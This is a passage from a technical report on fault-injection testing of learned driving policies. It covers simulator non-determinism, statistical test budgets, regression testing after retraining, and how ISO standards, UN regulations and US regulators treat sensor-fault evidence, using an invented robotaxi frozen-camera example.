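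Failures found by a search can also improve the hazard analysis. An engineer might have recorded a slight colour shift as harmless in an FMEA table, since pedestrians and cars remain visible. After FADE's traffic-light result, the engineer would add "misclassifies traffic-light colour" to the effects, then look for other causes of the same error, such as an ageing colour filter or a tinted protective window. The developer can then inject each of these as a new fault.

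## Testing a policy whose behaviour varies or changes

Suppose a search finds a camera freeze that makes the robotaxi hit the pedestrian. An engineer repeats the run with the same settings to study the failure, and this time the car stops. Engineers often call such a policy "non-deterministic", but they use the word for four things that need different tests.

### Four meanings of non-determinism

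Some policies draw random numbers while they drive. A diffusion planner, for example, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path, so the same sensor data can lead to different paths. *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that for a drone flying among obstacles, even small random differences in its path can cause a collision.

The computer and the simulator can also introduce variation. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that the rounding itself is repeatable. Results differ only when the order changes, as it can when a graphics processor splits the work among many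 cores. A busy computer can also cause variation by processing an image one cycle late.

A network with fixed weights that draws no random numbers and always calculates in the same order is deterministic, so identical data produce identical commands. It can still be unpredictable, because a tiny change in the image may switch its output from braking to driving on. Repeating an identical run never reveals this sensitivity. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes determinism from "determinacy", which would allow testers to infer the results of other tests from one. If a determinate car brakes from 50 km/h and stops in time, it would also stop in time if a test began at any point along that run. A simple braking rule may have this property, but nobody can assume that a neural network does.

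Finally, retraining changes the weights, so the new version may respond differently to the same data.

| Source of variation | Same version, identical sensor data | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in the policy | Commands may differ | Test many random seeds |
| Timing and rounding | Commands may differ slightly | Repeat runs and limit the computer's load |
| Sensitivity to small input changes | Commands are identical | Vary the scene slightly |
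| Retraining | Not applicable, as the version is new | Test the new version |

Training is stochastic, but a finished network can score consistently across repeated tests. *SUV* (2026) reports six evaluations of a learned planner with fixed weights and a fixed random seed on 12,146 recorded scenes, all with the same average score to two decimal places. Delseny and colleagues' description of learning-based algorithms as "fundamentally stochastic" and classical ones as essentially deterministic can therefore mislead when applied to a finished network.

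Fixing the seed makes a test repeatable, but it can hide failures. If the robotaxi's policy fails with 5% of seeds and the developer tests only one seed, there is a 95% chance of seeing no failure, however often the developer repeats the run. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) avoids this in a study of robot manipulation by running each of 720 fixed scenes with 16 different policy seeds. It counts a scene as covered if at least one of several runs succeeds. That suits its aim of picking the best of several sampled actions, but a robotaxi has to succeed every time. A policy that succeeds in 90% of runs will almost certainly succeed at least once in 16 attempts, but has only a 19% chance of succeeding in all 16.

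### How much simulated drives vary

Chance and colleagues measured variation in CARLA without any driving policy. They moved vehicles and pedestrians along fixed paths in six simple scenes and ran each scene 1,000 times. The standard deviation of a vehicle's position reached 7 cm without a collision and 59 cm when a vehicle hit a pedestrian. Even a car that took no part in the collision began to deviate about five seconds later. The variation stayed below 1 cm when they ignored everything after a collision and kept the computer's load at or below about 75%.

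In an initial test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost exactly and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, 100 repeats would have a 74% chance of including no such deviation.

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) found the same sensitivity to collisions in CARLA. Five runs with the same seed gave a driving score of either 53.7 or 32.2, and the runs matched exactly until a collision. The lower score is 0.6 times the higher one, and 0.6 is CARLA's usual penalty factor for hitting a vehicle, so the two outcomes probably differ by one counted collision. Testers can avoid this variation by ending each run at the first collision, but then they can't learn what the car does afterward.

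*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA's pedestrians move randomly even with a fixed seed. In the experiment by Chance and colleagues, however, pedestrians on scripted paths varied by less than a billionth of a millimetre. A tester who wants the pedestrian to step out at the crossing exactly one second after the freeze should therefore script the path.

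When a driving policy controls the car, small differences can grow. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran TransFuser++ ten times on each of 128 CARLA scenarios. In 40 of them (31.3%), the number of rule violations changed between runs. At one four-way junction, depending on the run, the car got through safely, hit a red car, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then caused several collisions.

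Some of these changes were in the collision count rather than the driving. In the most variable scenario, the car drove through a street barrier every time because of a software bug, but CARLA counted from zero to five collisions. A second simulator, MetaDrive, gave identical results in all ten runs of 200 scenarios, though with a different policy and simpler scenes without pedestrians.

Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that TransFuser++ did not contribute to the variation, because its weights were fixed and they could control its randomness. The differences do seem to have begun outside the policy, but the policy can still affect how large they become. The researchers suspect that, at the junction, slight differences in vehicle position led to completely different behaviour, and a less sensitive policy might have made the same decision each time. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free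 Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) offers some support. On one hard-braking route in CARLA, a rule-based driver drove at exactly the same speeds in all three runs, while one trained by reinforcement learning diverged substantially.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) compared several drivers by running each test ten times. The table shows how often a test passed in some runs and failed in others.

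| Simulator and driver | Tests | Lane keeping | Distance from other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | 6% | 7% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular, with neural networks) | 1,000 | 1% | 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 100 | 40% | 4% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 67% | 74% |

Amini and colleagues conclude that Pylot gives more consistent results than Transfuser, which is true for lane keeping but not for distance from other vehicles. The 40% may also partly reflect where the pass threshold lies, since a small variation changes the verdict only when the measured value is close to it.

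Some researchers discard tests whose results change between runs, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did with 1% to 5% of its tests. For a robustness claim this is a mistake, because it can remove the scenes in which the policy is closest to failing. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 tests with varying results and found physically impossible events in only one. When they ran about 1,000 random Pylot tests once each, they found 19 in which the car came too close to another vehicle, compared with 66 when they ran each test ten times.

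*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses another remedy, which is to combine the results of several simulators. This can expose simulator errors, but a failure that occurs in only one simulator may still be real.

### Why one reference run is not enough

Fault-injection testers traditionally make one run without the fault, often called a golden run, and attribute any difference in the faulty run to the fault. This works when the system always behaves the same way under the same conditions, but otherwise it produces false alarms and misses real effects.

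Suppose the robotaxi fails a certain scene in 10% of runs, whether or not the camera is frozen. If a tester runs the scene once with a live camera and once with a frozen one, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the robotaxi passes the first run and fails the second. If the same were true of 4,000 combinations of fault and scene, the tester would wrongly blame the fault in about 360 of them. If the freeze instead raised the failure rate from 10% to 30%, a single pair of runs would show a pass followed by a failure only 27% of the time, so the tester would usually miss the effect.

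A policy that draws random numbers can behave differently on repeated runs, even in a deterministic simulator. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift-dispatching system with a deterministic simulator. The system's software assigns lifts with a genetic algorithm, so repeated runs can still send different lifts to the same passengers.

The correction loop in *FaultGene* has a similar weakness, although its reference run already contains the fault. It treats a generated test as inconsistent if any feature of the drive differs from that single run by more than a threshold, so the developers can't tell a badly written test from ordinary variation. Kayotee's approach of measuring the normal range over many fault-free runs is safer.

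### Repeated pairs and a confidence bound

A tester can replace the single comparison with many pairs. Each pair uses the same scene and seed, once with the fault and once without, and the seed changes from pair to pair. Here is an invented result for 100 pairs at the crossing:

| | Frozen camera: stops | Frozen camera: fails |
|---|---|---|
| Live camera: stops | 84 | 12 |
| Live camera: fails | 1 | 3 |

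Only the 13 pairs with different outcomes are evidence of whether the freeze matters. If it had no effect, the frozen-camera run should do worse in about half of them. The chance of it doing worse in 12 or more would be 14/8,192, or about 0.2%, so the freeze almost certainly does harm.

Such comparisons need enough failures. In *MOVER* (2026), one version of a planner produced 18 collisions and another 29 among 15,357 checks on recorded drives. By the paper's own calculation, a difference at least as large as this 38% reduction would arise by chance 14% of the time. That calculation also treats the checks as independent, although several come from the same moment of driving. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) avoids this error by treating each whole scenario as one sample, so a one-minute drive at 10 decisions per second would count as one test rather than 600.

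Pairs show whether a fault makes the policy perform worse, but a robustness claim also needs an upper bound on how often the policy fails with the fault present. In the invented example, the policy failed 15 times in 100, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 22% (at 95% confidence).

Suppose the developer wants to claim a pass rate of at least 99%. If the true rate were exactly 99%, the chance of n passes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. The developer needs enough runs to make that chance less than 5%:

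n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The claim needs 299 runs without a failure. If the test plan allowed for failures from the start, the developer can still support the claim with one failure in 473 runs or two in 628.

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) reports that the CARLA leaderboard, a public ranking of driving policies, repeats its routes five times. By the same formula, five clean runs of a scene rule out only failure rates above 45%. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least ten runs of each of 30 scenarios to check whether results vary. Ten clean runs rule out failure rates above 26%, which is useful for spotting an unreliable scenario but far from enough to support a claim of 99%.

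The formula also assumes that the runs are independent samples of the conditions in the claim. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, 299 repeats of the same scene all give the same result and count as one sample. The tester has to vary what would vary on the road, such as the pedestrian's speed, the light and the exact moment of the freeze.

### The size of the full campaign

A developer who wants this assurance for 20 faults at four intensities in 50 scenes has 4,000 combinations to test:

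20 × 4 × 50 × 299 = 1,196,000 runs

FaultGene estimates that each run on the hardware bench takes two minutes of set-up and ten minutes of driving. At 12 minutes per run, the campaign takes 239,200 hours, or about 27 years on one bench. Software-only runs aren't necessarily shorter. Amini and colleagues needed 12 minutes per run with Transfuser, and the CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* averaged about 13. A developer can run many simulations in parallel, but running too many on one computer raises its load, which increased the variation in the tests by Chance and colleagues.

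Even this campaign gives 95% confidence only for each combination separately. If the policy's true pass rate were just under 99% in all 4,000 combinations, about 200 would still pass by luck. A simple correction for 95% confidence in all of them at once is to divide the 5% by 4,000, which raises the requirement to 1,124 clean runs per combination, or nearly 4.5 million in total. A good policy can also fail the test by bad luck. A policy with a true pass rate of 99.9% has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 runs.

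### Cutting the number of runs

Pooling treats the results of many combinations as one sample. If the developer draws 299 runs at random from all 4,000 combinations and none fails, the average pass rate is at least 99% with 95% confidence. That takes about 60 hours. But an average failure rate of 1% could mean that 40 of the 4,000 combinations fail every time. Pooling therefore assumes that the average is what matters and that the tested mix resembles the mix on the road. Pooling within each fault is a reasonable compromise. It takes 5,980 runs, or 1,196 hours, and if none fails, at most two of a fault's 200 combinations could fail every time.

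Sequential testing lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the test must distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, with a 5% chance of error either way. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a standard rule, accepts the policy after 326 passes with no failures, or after 580 passes with one failure. It rejects the policy if a second failure comes within the first 185 runs. Sequential testing saves the most runs when the policy is bad. A policy that fails in 20% of runs reaches its second failure after ten runs on average.

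The added assumption is that the tester chose the stopping rule in advance and counts every run. A tester who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get 299 clean runs from almost any policy. With a failure rate of 1.5%, this takes about 6,000 runs on average.

Importance sampling (see the previous section) concentrates the runs on dangerous settings and then corrects for this. Suppose only 1% of real freezes are long, short ones are harmless, and the policy is allowed to fail in at most one freeze in 1,000. It can then fail in up to 10% of long freezes, and 29 long-freeze runs without a failure are enough to show that it meets this limit. If long freezes make up 5% of the total instead, the limit falls to 2% and the developer needs 149 such runs. The method assumes that the developer knows the real share of long freezes and is right that short ones are harmless.

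### Fault frequency and the allowed failure rate

A 99% pass rate may be far too low for a fault that occurs every day and needlessly strict for one that occurs once in the life of a fleet. The developer can choose a suitable rate by multiplying the fault's frequency by the probability that the policy fails when the fault occurs.

ISO 26262 has a numerical target for random hardware failures. For a safety goal rated ASIL D, such failures should violate the goal less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour on average, or once in 100 million hours. If a camera freezes undetected once in 100,000 hours, then

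10⁻⁵ per hour × p ≤ 10⁻⁸ per hour, so p ≤ 10⁻³.

The policy may fail in at most one freeze in 1,000. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure, or 599 hours on one bench.

The target is a combined limit for all the hardware faults that could violate the goal. If 20 equally frequent faults share that limit equally, each may cause a failure in at most one case in 20,000, and showing this takes about 60,000 runs without a failure for each fault.

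A monitor can greatly reduce the testing burden. In the earlier fault-tree example, a monitor caught 99% of freezes, so the policy faced an undetected freeze only once in a million hours. The policy could then fail in one in 100 of those undetected freezes, and 299 clean runs would be enough. The developer would also need evidence that the monitor is that reliable.

A developer also needs evidence of how often a fault occurs. If undetected freezes occur once in 10,000 hours instead of once in 100,000, the policy needs 29,956 clean runs. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs less than once in 100,000 hours, a developer needs about 300,000 hours of operation without it. A fleet of 100 cars driving ten hours a day would take 300 days to accumulate those hours.

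The 2,995 runs should all include a pedestrian for whom the car has to brake. Most freezes may happen when nobody is on the crossing, but the ASIL already accounts for the chance that a pedestrian is there through the exposure rating. Dividing the target failure rate by that chance to relax it would count the chance twice.

### Whether the hardware target suits learned software

ISO 26262 applies this target to hardware that fails at random, such as a chip that wears out. For software, Salay and Czarnecki explain, the standard relies on rigorous development to make the error rate acceptably low, rather than focusing on measuring it. A series of simulated runs without a failure therefore doesn't replace the development work that ASIL D requires. The policy is software, and the freeze in the crossing scene also comes from a firmware bug, so the hardware target strictly covers neither the fault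 nor the policy's response.

The usual reason for not assigning software a failure rate is that a program doesn't wear out, and a given input either triggers a bug or doesn't. The same is true of a network with fixed weights. Its "failure rate" mostly measures how often it encounters inputs it handles badly, so the rate changes when the car moves to another city, even though the policy stays the same. A worn-out chip affects one car, but all robotaxis running the same version of the policy share its blind spots. Low morning sun could make many of them fail at once, a risk that can't be seen from an average hourly rate.

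There are still good reasons to use a number. Many of the standard's software methods don't work for neural networks, so rigorous development provides less assurance than it would for ordinary code. A policy that has to make up for a failed camera also acts much like a safety mechanism for hardware, and engineers routinely ask what share of faults such a mechanism catches.

The 10⁻⁸ figure is probably most defensible as a budget for deciding how many runs each fault needs. A developer can use it to see that 300 runs are too few for a common fault and may be enough for a very rare one. Reporting 2,995 clean runs as proof that the policy "meets ASIL D" would be wrong.

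### After a model update

Suppose the developer retrains the robotaxi's policy to handle cyclists better and releases it as version 8. The 299 frozen-camera runs that version 7 passed are still evidence about version 7, but they don't establish a pass rate for version 8.

It is hard to predict how much retraining will change a policy. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three errors in a trained model: the model family may be unable to represent the right function, the training data are only a sample, and the optimisation may stop short of the best solution. New data change the second error, and even a new random seed can change the third. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022) found that driving results in CARLA shifted when the researchers retrained a model on the same data with a different seed, and also when they re-evaluated the same model. A difference between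 versions 7 and 8 in a single evaluation may therefore not come from the retraining.

The hazard analysis, the fault models, the measured frequency of freezes and the pass criterion carry over from the earlier work because they don't depend on the policy's weights. Tests of a separate monitor also remain valid if neither the monitor nor its inputs have changed. The old failures show where to look first.

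Regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on a new version, can restore part of the rest. One run of each of the 4,000 combinations takes 800 hours on one bench, or a little over three days on ten. If retraining has raised the failure rate from zero to 10% in 100 of the combinations, the developer is almost certain to see at least one failure. If the rate has risen in only one combination, a single run will miss the change 90% of the time, and the developer would need 29 runs of that combination for a 95% chance of catching it.

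A regression test can fail even when the update did no harm. *SensoDat* (2024) points out that tests with varying results can block a software release without revealing any bug in the driving system. The remedy is again to run paired tests, this time with the old and new versions in the same scenes and with the same seeds. *MOVER* uses this design to compare planning methods, with three training seeds and 220 routes per seed. Repeating the training with different seeds also shows how much of a difference comes from chance in training.

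Choosing among retrained versions by their test results weakens those results as evidence of robustness. If a developer trains 20 versions that each fail in 1% of runs and tests each one in 299 runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will have no failures. The developer should therefore retest the chosen version on scenes that were not used to choose it.

To restore the original claim for one fault, the developer has to repeat the 299 runs on version 8, which takes about 60 hours on one bench. Repeating the full campaign for a new version every month would require more than 330 benches running continuously. Test-time adaptation makes the problem harder because the policy changes while the car is driving, so there is no fixed version to retest. The developer then has to test the adaptation procedure itself, using many different driving histories before the camera freezes.

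## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

A developer whose policy completes 299 frozen-camera runs without a failure must still convince someone outside the project that the runs are evidence of robustness. Depending on the country, that may be an independent assessor, an official who can refuse to approve the vehicle, or a crash investigator. They work from different documents, some voluntary and some legally binding. Most of these documents govern how the developer argues for safety but let the developer choose which sensor faults to test.

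### Voluntary standards

ISO 26262 grades its recommendations on fault injection by ASIL. Its tables of test methods for hardware, software and the integrated system recommend fault injection at ASIL A and highly recommend it at ASIL D, while the grades for B and C vary from table to table. A developer who uses another method has to justify it. If the safety goal at the crossing keeps its ASIL D rating, an assessor will expect fault injection tests in the file. But the tables don't specify which faults to inject, so corrupting one variable in the braking software counts as fault injection, and so does freezing the camera for 1.5 seconds.

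Part 5 of the standard, on hardware, comes closer to a fault list. One of its annexes gives typical failure modes for engineers to consider when they estimate what share of failures a monitor catches. For sensors, these include values out of range, offsets, values stuck within the normal range, and oscillations. For data links, they include lost, delayed, corrupted and repeated messages. The robotaxi's camera fits "stuck within the normal range" quite well. However, the annex is informative, which means developers don't have to follow it. It also suits a wheel-speed sensor better than a camera, because "out of range" has a clear meaning for a sensor that outputs one number but doesn't help developers decide where to put mud on a simulated lens.

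ISO 21448 calls for different evidence on known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The developer tests the known ones directly and changes the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. To find unknown ones, the developer has to explore, for instance by adding noise to sensor signals, feeding in randomized inputs or driving long distances on public roads. In the FADE experiments, a search found that a yellow tint made Apollo drive through traffic lights. This turned an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one, and a successful fix would make it harmless. Automated search is therefore legitimate evidence under ISO 21448, but the developer sets the acceptance criterion and decides how much searching is enough.

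In 2024, ISO published a machine learning supplement to the two older standards, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The developer writes safety requirements for the AI component, applies them to the training and test data, and assembles an argument that the component meets them. If the robotaxi's developer trained the policy on frozen images, it would have to explain in that argument why those images represent the freezes that matter. This process partly makes up for the neural network's lack of a specification.

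ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification for the automated driving system as a whole. According to the scope in BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, it gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating safety at levels 3 and 4, from design to activities after deployment. It exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published, so the exemption probably applies to many of the robotaxis now on the road.

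UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) is an American standard for autonomous products. It is built around the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many hazards, pitfalls and other prompts that the developer must address or justify leaving out, and an independent assessor then checks the argument. Of the voluntary documents, UL 4600 makes it hardest to overlook a type of sensor failure, but it sets no pass mark for driving.

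None of these five documents binds a developer unless a law or contract makes it binding. However, a developer who ignores all five may have trouble justifying that decision after a crash.

### The two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and a matching Global Technical Regulation, now GTR No. 26. Both cover automated driving systems and have closely aligned technical requirements, but they differ legally. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which a national authority approves a type of vehicle and other countries recognize the approval. GTR No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a type approval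 authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, while a designated assessor does so under the GTR.

Neither instrument took effect on adoption. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that entry into force was expected in roughly one month, but the formal notice for Regulation No. 185 (United Nations, 2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027.

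The global technical regulation (GTR) is already in the UN's registry. The session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, records a consensus vote that included China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States, with three abstentions. But registration doesn't create national law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and tells the UN why if it finds it can't.

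**Failure situations.** Paragraph 6.1.4.2 of the regulation concerns "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". Under a guidance proposal summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, these words have no distinct meanings, though engineers used to ISO 26262 might expect them to. Together they cover any failure in the system's ability to drive within its operational design domain. The proposal describes three kinds of failure: problems that other vehicle systems signal with a warning, problems without a warning that a driver would notice, and faults inside the automated driving system itself. The frozen camera is the third kind, whether or not it reports the fault. Mud on the lens seems to count as a failure too, since it reduces the system's ability to drive. This reading is close to the broad sense of "sensor fault" that perception researchers use.

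The safety case must also explain how the system responds. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a late amendment to paragraph 5.3.1.16 of the GTR covers fallback, redundancy, diverse systems, and the removal of automated driving functions. For the robotaxi, a developer could write that lidar and radar make up for the frozen camera, that a monitor detects the freeze, and that the car then pulls over. The assessor should then find the test that supports each statement.

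The UN texts call the result of a fallback a "mitigated risk condition". Under an SAE proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a system that leaves its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules. This applies whether or not the system has a human fallback user, so a robotaxi with nobody on board to take over would have to meet the same standard.

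Much about fallback remains unsettled. In September 2026 the UK submitted a paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, with open questions about how to define the mitigated risk condition and what the vehicle must do after reaching it. Until experts answer them, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a robotaxi that stops before a crossing and stays there has passed.

The drafting papers contain one relevant number, a deceleration threshold starting at 4 m/s², in an amendment to an annex table that also refers to fallback. If a robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h and its camera image freezes 40 m before the crossing, it must start braking within about 1.1 seconds to stop in time while staying below 4 m/s². The monitor that waits for ten identical images would use up nearly all of that time.

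The regulation requires "sufficient" tests of the fallback response. In a European Commission proposal, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, "sufficient" refers to the scope of the tests. The proposal encourages the manufacturer to explain its choice of scenarios and justify their number. The revision removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Under this guidance, a developer could submit 30 fallback tests with a good explanation, although 30 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 9%. An assessor who wants a bound on the failure rate will have to request one.

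A paragraph added to the GTR in June 2026 requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Such a record is more useful than a general assurance that the simulator is realistic. For the crossing scene, it might state that the rendered images have no camera noise, that the lidar model overstates the strength of echoes weakened by fog, and that nobody has compared the simulated mud patterns with real mud. The assessor could then accept the freeze results and give the mud results much less weight.

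Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft GTR, describes authorities evaluating whether the test environments are suitable and requiring demonstrations, audits or extra tests where necessary. Under the Commission's guidance proposals, these confirmatory tests could take place inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, and they could be virtual provided they stay within what the toolchain can do. If the manufacturer's simulator can't repeat a camera image with a fresh time stamp, for example, an assessor can't use it to check a silent freeze and would need a track test or the vehicle's real computer.

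The GTR and the regulation cover traffic in detail, and one annex table lists the behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. The session reports, amendment summaries and guidance proposals describe no comparable table of sensor faults. This fits the approach that the drafting group's Japanese co-chair described in March 2026. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

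The proposed guidance on coverage similarly suggests judging coverage by the operating environment, the system's driving skills, the types of scenario and compliance with road rules, along with how these depend on one another. No single item is enough under the guidance. Faults are not a separate item, so a developer could provide evidence for all four without addressing a frozen camera. A careful assessor would catch the omission by comparing the coverage evidence with the required description of failure responses.

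The final guidance is still pending, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records a plan to consider it for adoption in March 2027. End-to-end systems may need more than guidance. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the drafting group first identify the problems these systems raise, then discuss requirements specific to them, and only then amend the text. Japan's concerns include reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the root cause of an accident. Both affect fault tests, because an assessor who can't reproduce a failure or trace it to a fault such as a frozen camera will struggle to decide whether the developer has fixed it.

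A separate UN paper on artificial intelligence in vehicles, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, is clearer about retraining. It treats a retrained system as a new version that must be validated, verified and assessed again before a controlled software update. The paper doesn't specify how many of the old tests to repeat.

Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles after deployment. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have them report failures that compromise the driving task, including a loss of redundancy. These reports could eventually give developers the data they lack on how often faults occur. Silent freezes would be harder to count, because manufacturers can report only the failures they notice.

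The amended GTR also requires recording images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. At the crossing, the freeze begins 2.9 seconds before a car that doesn't brake reaches the pedestrian. If the recorder stores what the policy received, investigators would see live images followed by 2.9 seconds of identical ones, and could identify the fault without any report from the camera.

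### European, Chinese and US rules

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets binding EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Its consolidated text of March 2026 provides for a safety management system, parameters for traffic scenarios, criteria for assessing the manufacturer's safety concept, and criteria for judging validation results, especially those from virtual toolchains. The recital listing these contents includes no equivalent parameters for sensor faults. A 2026 amendment keeps the technical specifications and the assessment method in different annexes and adds separate requirements for automated valet parking. Systems that assist a human driver come under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024.

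China published a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Chinese delegate describes the national rules as based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. After a failure, a level 4 vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. This rule is more specific than the UN's about where to stop, so a tester can check, for example, that a robotaxi doesn't stop in traffic when it loses one camera but can still reach the kerb.

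The United States has no federal approval step for a driving policy. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. Those standards were written for vehicles with drivers. NHTSA has examined how 81 of them could apply to automated vehicles, but that work concerns conformity with existing standards and doesn't test how a policy handles a frozen camera.

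NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and the updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and on advanced methods of verification and validation. Even a detailed chapter on fault injection would not be binding unless NHTSA turned it into a rule.

| Instrument | Binding? | How the sensor faults are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No | The developer's safety analysis, helped by an annex of typical failure modes |
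| ISO 21448 | No | The developer's search for triggering conditions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | The developer's safety requirements for the AI component |
| ISO/TS 5083 | No | The developer's plan for verification and validation |
| UL 4600 | No | The developer's answers to the standard's prompts |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Yes, once in force and in countries that apply it | The safety case, which the approval authority reviews |
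| GTR No. 26 | Only after national adoption | The safety case, which an assessor reviews |
| EU 2022/1426 | Yes | The safety concept, which the approval authority assesses |
| US federal law | Yes, but with no specific test for automated driving | The manufacturer before deployment, and investigators after a suspected defect |

### What US investigators examine after deployment

US oversight comes mostly after deployment, so defect investigations are a good guide to the evidence a developer may have to produce. In October 2024 NHTSA opened one into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, covering about 2.4 million cars, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigators set out to learn whether the software could detect reduced visibility and respond properly, whether similar crashes had happened, and how Tesla's updates had affected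 its performance in such conditions.

Glare would come under ISO 21448, not ISO 26262, but the test in US defect law is whether the vehicle poses an unreasonable risk to safety, whichever standard applies. A developer who had tested only ISO 26262 faults would have little evidence to show a US investigator looking into a glare problem. More useful evidence would be a set of runs in which glare or dust increases step by step, with a record of when the system detects it and where the car starts to brake.

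The Tesla software requires a driver to supervise it, so the investigation isn't a direct precedent for a robotaxi. Regulators would probably look even more closely at detection in a robotaxi, because there is no driver on board to see a pedestrian and brake.

Four crashes don't give a failure rate either, because the number of drives through glare and fog without a crash is unknown. Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on the draft GTR, makes the same point about crash reporting in general and calls for data on distance travelled with the system engaged. But investigators don't need a rate to open a case. They look for counterexamples, as in an automated search, and a few crashes with a common cause can be enough to challenge a developer's claim.

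Zoox's July 2026 recall concerned smoke, which, like fog, can affect cameras and lidar together. A fault campaign therefore has to degrade both at once. US recall rules require a manufacturer to describe the defect, the events that led to its discovery, and the remedy. When the remedy is a software update, the regulator also needs evidence about the updated version, including whether a fix for smoke has made the car brake for harmless steam from a manhole.

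### A safety case for the crossing

A developer might set out the case for the frozen camera as follows, using invented evidence. The top claim is that version 7 stops short of an occupied crossing, on dry city streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h, when the front camera silently repeats its last image for at most 1.5 seconds. Longer freezes need a separate case. The developer allows at most one failure in 100 million hours, using the hardware target for ASIL D as a budget.

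| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The simulated freeze matches the real one | Engineers triggered the firmware bug in a real camera and compared its images and time stamps with the simulator's | Another bug may freeze the camera differently |
| 2. The camera freezes at most once in 10,000 hours | Engineers checked 30,000 hours of recorded images and found no freeze | The recordings may come from newer cameras than those in the fleet |
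| 3. The monitor misses at most one freeze in 100 | It caught all 299 freezes injected on the vehicle's real computer | Real freezes may be harder to catch than injected ones |
| 4. The policy fails in at most one missed freeze in 100 | It stopped in all 299 closed-loop runs, with the monitor off and a pedestrian present | The simulated lidar may show the pedestrian too clearly |
| 5. Lidar or radar made the car stop | The car hit the pedestrian in control runs that removed the pedestrian from all sensor data | The controls cover only some of the scenes |
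| 6. The fleet runs version 7 | Each car reports its software version | An update ends the case until the developer repeats the tests |

Claims 2, 3 and 4 supply the numbers:

10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is once in 100 million hours, so the case just meets its budget. But this one fault uses the whole budget, leaving no allowance for mud, delays or a loose lidar connector. Each of the three limits holds with 95% confidence, so there is up to a 15% chance that at least one is wrong. A developer with many faults to cover would need a much better monitor or many more runs.

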